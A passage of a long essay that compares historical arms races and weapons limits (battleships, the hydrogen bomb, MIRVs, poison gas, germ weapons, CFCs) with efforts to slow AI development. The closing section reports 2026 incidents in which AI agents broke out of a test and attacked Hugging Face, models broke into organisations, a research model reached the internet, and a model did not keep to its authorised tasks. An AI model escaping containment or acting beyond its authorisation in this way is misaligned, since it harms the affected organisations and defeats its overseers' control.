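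Sakharov's testimony weakens the majority's hope of leading by example, but it hardly affects York's argument, because York already assumes that the Soviets would have gone ahead. The two men were answering different questions. Stalin would probably have exploited American restraint, and the United States could probably have let him try for a few years without serious danger. Truman had no way to know that such a delay would be safe. But his advisers could have told him that, besides building at once or never building, he could wait for evidence of Soviet progress.

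The race to build the hydrogen bomb also harmed people in peacetime. In March 1954, an American test at Bikini Atoll was far larger than its designers expected and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the boat's 23 crewmen died that September. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance the same year, partly because he had opposed the bomb.

### Multiple warheads, 1968–1975

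Until the late 1960s, a missile could hit only one target. American engineers then developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to different places. The Pentagon's main public reason was that many warheads could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building. Military planners also liked being able to cover more targets without buying more missiles.

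In Robert Jervis's terms, MIRVs, which let one missile carry warheads for several targets, gave the advantage to the offense. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, destroying the other side's force would take 2,000 missiles, twice what the attacker has. With ten warheads per missile, it would take only 200, leaving the attacker with 800. Both countries then have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

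The United States first tested MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets, in August 1968. The next year Edward Brooke, a Republican senator, urged President Nixon to suspend the tests. Satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so a ban would be much easier to verify if no country had finished testing. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. Most critics of MIRVs argued about stability and cost and said little about morality.

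That same month, American negotiators in Vienna offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs if inspectors could visit Soviet missile sites. The Soviet Union was almost certain to reject this offer because it had always refused such visits. It proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which the United States was almost certain to reject. Nobody could have verified the ban on production, and testing would have let the Soviet Union, which had not yet tested a MIRV, catch up.

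The first American MIRVs entered service in June 1970. The arms agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads. The accompanying treaty on missile defence removed the main public argument for MIRVs, but deployment continued. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them about two years later, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. By the end of the decade, American officials were warning that these missiles could destroy American silos, and were planning an expensive new missile in response. The number of American strategic warheads had more than doubled since 1970, and the Soviet number had roughly tripled. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs before it arrived.

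### Why did the races continue?

| | Battleships | Baruch Plan | Hydrogen bomb | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Would the main offer have preserved a lead?** | Yes, Britain's | Yes, America's | Nobody made an offer | Yes, America's |
| **Could rivals have checked a limit?** | Yes, fairly easily | Only with inspectors | Tests, but not research | Tests, but not warheads on missiles |
| **Was the rival already at work?** | Yes | Yes, in secret | Yes, in secret | Yes, but it had not tested |

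The most common obstacle was that the country asking for restraint was ahead. Britain wanted to stop when it had more battleships, and the United States wanted to stop when it alone had atomic bombs and, later, when it alone had tested MIRVs. This fits E. H. Carr's argument that dominant powers present their own interests as the common good. A rival might still have accepted some of these offers, because stopping while behind is better than losing the race, but Tirpitz and Stalin both expected to catch up. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and his co-authors draw the same lesson for AI, arguing that a proposal that locks in one country's advantage is unlikely to look fair to its rivals.

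The calls for restraint also came too late in all four cases, after each programme had gained powerful supporters. Tirpitz had his navy laws, Stalin had his crash programme, and Teller had allies in Congress and the Pentagon. MIRVs were closest to being stopped in 1968, before the first test, when few people outside the government knew about them.

The difficulty of checking an agreement explains only some of these races. It mattered a great deal in 1946 and contributed to the failure to limit MIRVs, but Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships and still failed to agree. Governments sometimes exaggerated the threat, as the British did in 1909, but in 1946 many American officials underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

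These races are also a weaker test of moral appeals than they seem. The strongest moral case, against the hydrogen bomb, was made to the president in a report that stayed secret for 25 years. Campbell-Bannerman and Baruch appealed publicly to the world, but each represented the country that was ahead.

Historians disagree most about whether any of the agreements could have been reached. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, called the hydrogen bomb a missed chance because Truman never asked Moscow whether it would join a test ban. Sakharov's account suggests that Stalin would have refused or cheated. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation in Vienna, thought the White House had attached inspections to its MIRV offer knowing that they would make it fail. Kissinger blamed Soviet lack of interest and opposition from the American military. The historian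 John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that some of Nixon's officials wanted limits on numbers so that they could compete in quality, where the United States was stronger.

Historians disagree about the consequences of the battleship race between Britain and Germany. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), treats the German fleet as a central reason why Britain came to see Germany as an enemy. On this view, Tirpitz's programme helped to bring Britain into the war against Germany in 1914. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), gives more weight to Britain's need for good relations with France and Russia, whose empires bordered its own. If he is right, a naval agreement in 1912 would have saved a great deal of money but perhaps changed little else.

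## When did rivals hold back, and why?

Britain and Germany failed to agree on a limit on battleships in 1912, but Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on one in 1922, and it lasted 14 years. Rivals have also given up, at least for a time, poison gas, open-air nuclear tests, missile defences, germ weapons and lasers designed to blind.

A realist could accept nearly all of Scharre and Lamberth's account of when and why states limit weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), they compare such cases by asking whether states wanted a limit and whether the limit was workable. States want a limit more if they consider the weapon horrible and less if they consider it useful. A limit is easier to keep if it is simple, if armies can obey it and check on each other, and if few countries have to take part. Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most. They argue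 that armies hold back in wartime because they fear the enemy will reply in kind, and that foreign disapproval has little effect.

### Battleships, 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets they could hardly afford. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships each country should scrap, including 30 American ones. The three governments signed a treaty with France and Italy the following February. In the preamble, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), they said they wanted "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament".

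The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new battleship for ten years.

Like Churchill's offer to Germany, the treaty preserved the leaders' advantage, and moral revulsion had little to do with it. Japan accepted because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought it would lose a race against American industry and end up further behind, whereas Admiral Tirpitz had expected Germany to catch up with Britain. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer with a smaller fleet. Hughes knew roughly how far Tokyo would give way, because American codebreakers were reading its telegrams.

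The treaty did not provide for inspections, perhaps because nobody thought a battleship could be hidden. The navies competed by building cruisers instead, until a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited those too. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. When the last talks failed, the Los Angeles Times wrote "So now for a naval race!", according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan then built battleships of more than 60,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit.

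A defensive realist can explain this history more easily than an offensive realist. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress did not want to pay for supremacy and settled for equality with Britain. The treaty ended when Japan's leaders chose to compete rather than accept second place.

### Poison gas in the Second World War

In 1899 European governments promised not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915 and argued that the promise covered only projectiles. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the First World War, killing about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas weapons again, though many governments declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used them first.

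All the major powers had chemical weapons in the Second World War, but they did not use them on European battlefields, apart from a few incidents in Poland. Moral scruples cannot explain Germany's restraint, since the Nazi government was murdering people in gas chambers on an enormous scale. Winston Churchill also dismissed them when he asked his military planners in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, writing that "it is absurd to consider morality on this topic". The planners advised against the attacks because gas would not be decisive and Germany could retaliate.

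Fear of retaliation also explains which countries were attacked with gas. Japan used gas against China, and Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and neither victim could retaliate with gas of its own. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too.

Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on the discovery that gas did not win battles. But this can't be the whole explanation, because General Alan Brooke, who commanded Britain's home forces from July 1940, later wrote that he had "every intention" of spraying mustard gas on the beaches if Germany invaded. Moral feeling also had some indirect effect. Many officers disliked gas, so their armies were less prepared to use it. President Roosevelt also publicly promised in 1943 not to use it first.

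The rule against gas was also simple, whereas the rules for submarines allowed them to sink merchant ships only after giving a warning and making sure the crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shoot, and Britain armed its merchant ships. Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rules at the start of both world wars but soon abandoned those restrictions. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

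### Nuclear tests and missile defences

Open-air nuclear tests spread fallout over the countries that ran them as well as everyone else. By the late 1950s scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and people in many countries were protesting. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The next month it set off the largest nuclear explosion ever, about 50 megatons.

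The three governments had been trying to ban all tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They had lowered their demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviets would accept no more than three. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators set underground tests aside and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

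The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and all three have kept to it. France and China refused to sign, and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Public alarm helped bring the treaty about, but it was easy to keep because the signatories could still test underground. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

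The American and Soviet governments limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, although hardly anyone felt moral revulsion against such defences. They did so because a working defence might let its owner strike first without fearing retaliation. The other side would then build more missiles to get through it, which cost less than building the defence. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The United States closed its only site in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

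The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1983 the Americans spotted a Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The radar was still years from working, so they had time to protest without copying it. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

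In June 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to it. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that mutual restraint was easier when there were only two great powers. Russia was also much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so the United States had less reason to fear its reaction.

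### Germ weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them, confined American research to defence and ordered existing stocks destroyed. He said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

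Moral and practical reasons both favoured Nixon's decision. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been urging the White House to give up germ weapons, and public anger was growing over American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and might spread disease among the attacker's own people. They are also much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal would gain if nobody had them. But they might still have been useful to the United States. Secret American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germ weapons could kill people over very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option.

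The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, since a vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a germ weapons plant.

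The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines but secretly developed weapons. At its peak, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people, by some estimates. Its staff worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

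In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Even Meselson considered this plausible, until he led a team to the city in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors. The American government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme.

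Some Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating too and that Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons was a trick, much as Sakharov thought Stalin would have dismissed American restraint over the hydrogen bomb. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former arms negotiator, has argued that double agents gave Moscow false reports of a secret American germ programme.

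The Soviet programme strongly supports the realist warning about unverified promises, but the United States suffered little from keeping its own promise. Nixon had not made his decision conditional on Soviet compliance, and American nuclear weapons could still deter a germ attack. This kind of unilateral restraint is prudent only if a government would be safe even if its rival cheated.

### Lasers designed to blind

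In 1995 governments added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Such weapons were close to being deployed. A Chinese company had shown one at arms fairs earlier that year, and the Pentagon cancelled a similar American weapon shortly before countries agreed to the ban. Scharre and Lamberth find that no country has since fielded one, though the protocol has no inspections.

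They observe that it is not obvious why blinding an enemy soldier is worse than killing him. Revulsion therefore seems to have mattered more in the ban on blinding lasers than in most arms agreements. Armies had little reason to resist the ban, because they may still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily or to guide bombs.

### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that altered bacteria might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten American colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that concerned them most. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reports that universities and companies all observed the pause. His source is Berg, who may have been biased because he helped call for the pause, but nobody has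 documented a serious breach.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safety rules. They recommended stricter containment for riskier experiments and the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as fears faded.

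The pause lasted only seven months and covered few experiments. The scientists asked to stop would have been among the first to catch an infection, and many also feared that doing nothing would lead politicians to impose stricter rules. The biotechnology industry hardly existed yet, so nobody was giving up large profits. Public funding bodies could later enforce the rules by withholding grants.

Vermeer notes that the five Soviet delegates joined the consensus, remarking that "a world partitioned politically could nevertheless hold an undivided scientific community". Their government was then setting up the secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. The norm that restrained scientists who published their work could not restrain a military project that outsiders could not see.

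Profit and prestige have since made such pauses harder to agree on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison for three years. Other researchers had known what he was doing and had not stopped him. When scientists called for a global moratorium, many of their leading colleagues opposed it.

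### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. DuPont disputed the warning and helped lead the industry's campaign against regulation, though it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely.

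In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont backed international limits on CFCs in September 1986, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over much of the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

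The evidence mattered, since DuPont's last change of mind came after a new scientific report. Money mattered too. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company was better placed than most of its rivals to sell the more expensive replacements. Some European officials suspected that this was why it supported a treaty. A law that applied to all producers also meant that DuPont would not lose customers to a competitor that kept selling cheap CFCs.

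Governments later tightened the Montreal Protocol, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. The treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out, and a fund helps poorer members comply. Anyone with the right instruments can check the result by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then fell sharply.

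### Comparing the cases

| Case | Role of moral revulsion | Other main reasons | Substitute | Could others check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships, 1922** | Small | Cost, fear of losing a race | Cruisers, aircraft carriers | Yes, mostly | Ended in 1936 |
| **Gas in Europe, 1939–45** | Some | Fear of retaliation, doubtful value | Explosives | Yes, once somebody used it | Held |
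| **Open-air nuclear tests, 1963** | Some | Fallout at home | Underground tests | Yes, from a distance | Signatories still comply |
| **Germ weapons, 1969–72** | Some | Doubtful value | Nuclear weapons | No | US stopped, Soviet Union cheated |
| **Missile defences, 1972** | None | Cost, fear of a bigger race | Nuclear deterrence | Yes, by satellite | US left in 2002 |
| **Blinding lasers, 1995** | Large | Limited value | Dazzling lasers | Only partly | Has held so far |
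| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Small | Fear of accidents and of regulation | Safer experiments | Partly | Became safety rules |
| **CFCs, 1987** | Some | Health, a market for replacements | New chemicals | Yes, by sampling air | Production almost ended |

In nearly every case where rivals held back, they could get much of what they wanted some other way. Moral revulsion helped to start several of the agreements, but it seems to have been the main reason for only the one on blinding lasers. The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale where nobody could check.

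### Did anyone want these technologies?

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that we underestimate how often governments hold back because we remember the weapons they built and forget the ones they abandoned.

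One objection is that such a list mostly counts things that nobody much wanted. Suppose governments dropped 45 of 50 weapons that were of little use to them, and one of ten that they badly wanted. They would have shown restraint in 77 per cent of all cases (46 of 60), but in only 10 per cent of cases where they badly wanted the weapon. Some of Maas's examples are also not deliberate restraint. Bureaucratic rivals blocked a Soviet version of the internet, for instance, and English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them.

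Maas replies that hindsight misleads here too, because once a government has dropped a technology, people tend to assume it would never have worked. He accepts that the real reasons for dropping it are often hard to separate. The best evidence is what officials expected before they decided. By that standard, germ weapons were not worthless, because American tests had gone well and the Soviet Union invested heavily in them.

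Japan's retreat from firearms, which Maas lists as a case, as do Scharre and Lamberth, supports the objection. Japanese armies used tens of thousands of guns in the 1590s, but after the Tokugawa family united the country in 1603, its government let production dwindle for 250 years. It never formally banned guns, and historians disagree about how far Japan gave them up. Japan had no serious enemies at home or abroad for most of that time. When American warships arrived in 1853, its coastal cannon were more than 200 years old, and it soon rearmed. England did not have the same peace, and Henry VIII, who had restricted guns to the rich in 1523, reversed himself in 1543 when he went to war with France.

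Nuclear weapons are the best reply to the objection, because few people doubt their value. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Many of those countries could rely on an ally's nuclear protection instead, and the superpowers pressed others to stop. But Argentina and Brazil were rivals without such protection, and both had secret nuclear programmes. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes and to inspect each other's plants. Neither had built a bomb, and both had recently replaced military rule with elected governments, so restraint was easier for them than it would be for two hostile great powers.

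### Which conditions does AI meet?

AI fails the most important of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions, because governments and firms expect it to be extremely useful. Maas points out that past projects were easier to abandon if their benefits were uncertain and they had no profitable uses during development, or if a single institution controlled them. AI companies earn money from each new model, and several firms in two rival countries are building them. Superintelligence also has no obvious substitute. Less dangerous AI systems could provide many of its medical and economic benefits, much as new chemicals replaced CFCs, but they could not give a government the military dominance that some people expect from superintelligence.

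A clear limit is also hard to draw. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to pledging in the late nineteenth century to do without industry. They think bans on particular military uses are more realistic. A ban on building superintelligence would be narrower than "no AI", but governments would still have to turn it into rules about something inspectors could measure.

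Controlling AI is more feasible in terms of the number of countries needed. The United States and China could impose most of the controls themselves, at least while the best systems need huge numbers of advanced chips and few companies can make them. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth were unsure whether very large-scale computing would prove worth its cost. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, which makes AI more valuable to its owners but also leaves more hardware for inspectors to find. Vermeer thinks that controls work best on physical things. The United States tried for decades to restrict the export of strong encryption, which is mostly software and mathematics, but determined people could still get it.

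The danger of losing control of AI may also give governments a selfish reason to stop, as fallout and ozone loss did. Scientists could measure strontium in teeth and ozone over Antarctica, but governments still disagree about how likely loss of control is.

### Could rivals verify an AI agreement?

Even if inspectors could tell dangerous AI from harmless AI, a country could pass an inspection and change its software the next day. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that are easier to see. Some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. An AI treaty might similarly limit how many advanced chips a data centre may connect together.

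In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that governments could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. Governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then, since armies will not let rivals examine the software in their drones. These estimates already assume that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly.

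Their proposed method for data centres is meant to protect secrets, and works roughly like this:

1. While a company trains or runs a model, trusted hardware produces short codes from the data and software involved. The codes reveal nothing about the contents, but they would no longer match if anyone changed the contents later.
2. The company sends encrypted copies of the data and software to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and guard.
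3. Computers there check that the copies match the codes and test whether the work obeyed the rules.
4. Each government learns the result of the test but never sees the other's data.

Some advanced chips already have security features that could produce the codes. Separate devices attached to a data centre's network could also produce them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build these devices within months, whereas putting new features into chips would take years. Inspectors would still have to make sure nobody tampers with the equipment. Governments would also need satellites and spies to look for data centres the other side had not declared. The most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover those as well.

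Verifying an AI agreement does not require any single check to be perfect. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposes six layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. If each layer missed half of all violations, independently of the others, all six together would miss one in 64. But a government that could fool one layer might be able to fool others. Much of the technology is also untested, and Baker says it needs significant progress before states can rely on it.

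Nuclear arms control gives some reason for hope. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, though weaker earlier systems did fail badly. Its author, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, is optimistic mainly about rules for AI development that uses very large amounts of computing power.

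Time may be the greatest difficulty. Five years is a long wait if AI keeps improving at its present pace, and the work has to begin before anyone knows whether there will be a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors into data centres, which would be quicker but would expose more secrets.

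A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot adequately monitor. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. Governments could do this with today's technology, but they would have to give up the ordinary uses of those chips along with the dangerous ones.

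## What have appeals to slow AI achieved so far?

No treaty limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Since 2023, scientists, public figures and eventually the heads of AI companies have called for slower development, and in 2026 two of those companies paused some of their work. It is hard to tell whether the appeals contributed, because security incidents helped prompt both pauses.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

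In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who registered a new AI company, xAI, that March. No leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so a short pause might not have delayed the company much, but he did not promise one.

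In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement included no specific demands, so they could sign without changing their plans. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, also signed. He was one of the few signatories who gave something up, having just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

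Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn from them how to control dangerous ones, and compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about technical research, but governments could have used the time to develop verification. Harack and colleagues expect verification of the computing inside data centres to take about five years to develop, so if governments had started in 2023, they would now be well over halfway through that work.

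The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence went further in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually joined them. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and several of them were raising money to build the superintelligence that the ban would have stopped.

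### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They also wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace.

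The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked only for preparation, not for anyone to slow down yet. He thinks this helped the letter attract so many supporters, because people could sign without agreeing on how urgent the danger was.

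John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, a public list of names can make each side more confident that the others will cooperate, even if it contains no new argument. The list is weaker evidence of what the signatories' employers would do if a rival got ahead.

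Most of the employees who signed the call for a slowdown probably risked little by doing so. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes statements from OpenAI and Anthropic supporting the general idea, while Meta declined to comment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, took a bigger risk. He resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Anthropic went public two months later, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*.

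### Amodei's call and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

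He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

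Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step and said he did not want to halt training. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse, but it would not stop a company from losing control of a system in its own laboratories. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

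The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Trump refused, Altman suggested the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. This was more an offer of a reward than a moral appeal.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that the call for a slowdown came from the company winning the race, and that AI firms should not be trusted to police themselves. E. H. Carr would have recognised the problem. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He presumably meant to reassure Americans, but preserving that lead gives a rival a reason to refuse, as Germany had before 1914 and the Soviet Union had in 1946. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance.

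### Would the firms have paused anyway?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. Most of the year's pauses directly followed these incidents.

| | What the company held back | Reason | How long |
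|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Training of its latest models for release | The July attack, and a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | Its models' break-ins | Several weeks |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training and internal use of its most capable models | The research model's internet access | 11 days |
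| **OpenAI, October** | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests | Shelved |
| **Anthropic, November** | The start of training for its next model | None of these incidents, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's pauses look like responses to the incidents rather than to the appeals. More than three years of public letters had not led any leading lab to announce a training pause before July 2026. Altman endorsed a slower pace in September, but OpenAI kept training its most capable models until the research model reached the internet about a week later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, once engineers had fixed the flaws they found. If OpenAI had stopped to give society more time, fixing its own network would not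 have been a reason to start again.

It is less clear whether appeals contributed to the August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the July attack and, separately, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's own safety policy might therefore have slowed the company down even without the attack. The appeals may also have influenced how its managers reacted. Pachocki had publicly asked for ways to slow AI three weeks before the company announced the pause.

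The company also had ordinary business reasons to stop, and a firm that cared only about money might have paused too. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any one of them could sue or take its business elsewhere.

OpenAI's two training pauses do not seem to have hurt it much. They lasted less than four weeks in total, not counting the longer delay to its largest run, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt more, because OpenAI gave up a planned product, but customers might not have wanted a model that ignored the limits on its work.

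### A pause without an incident

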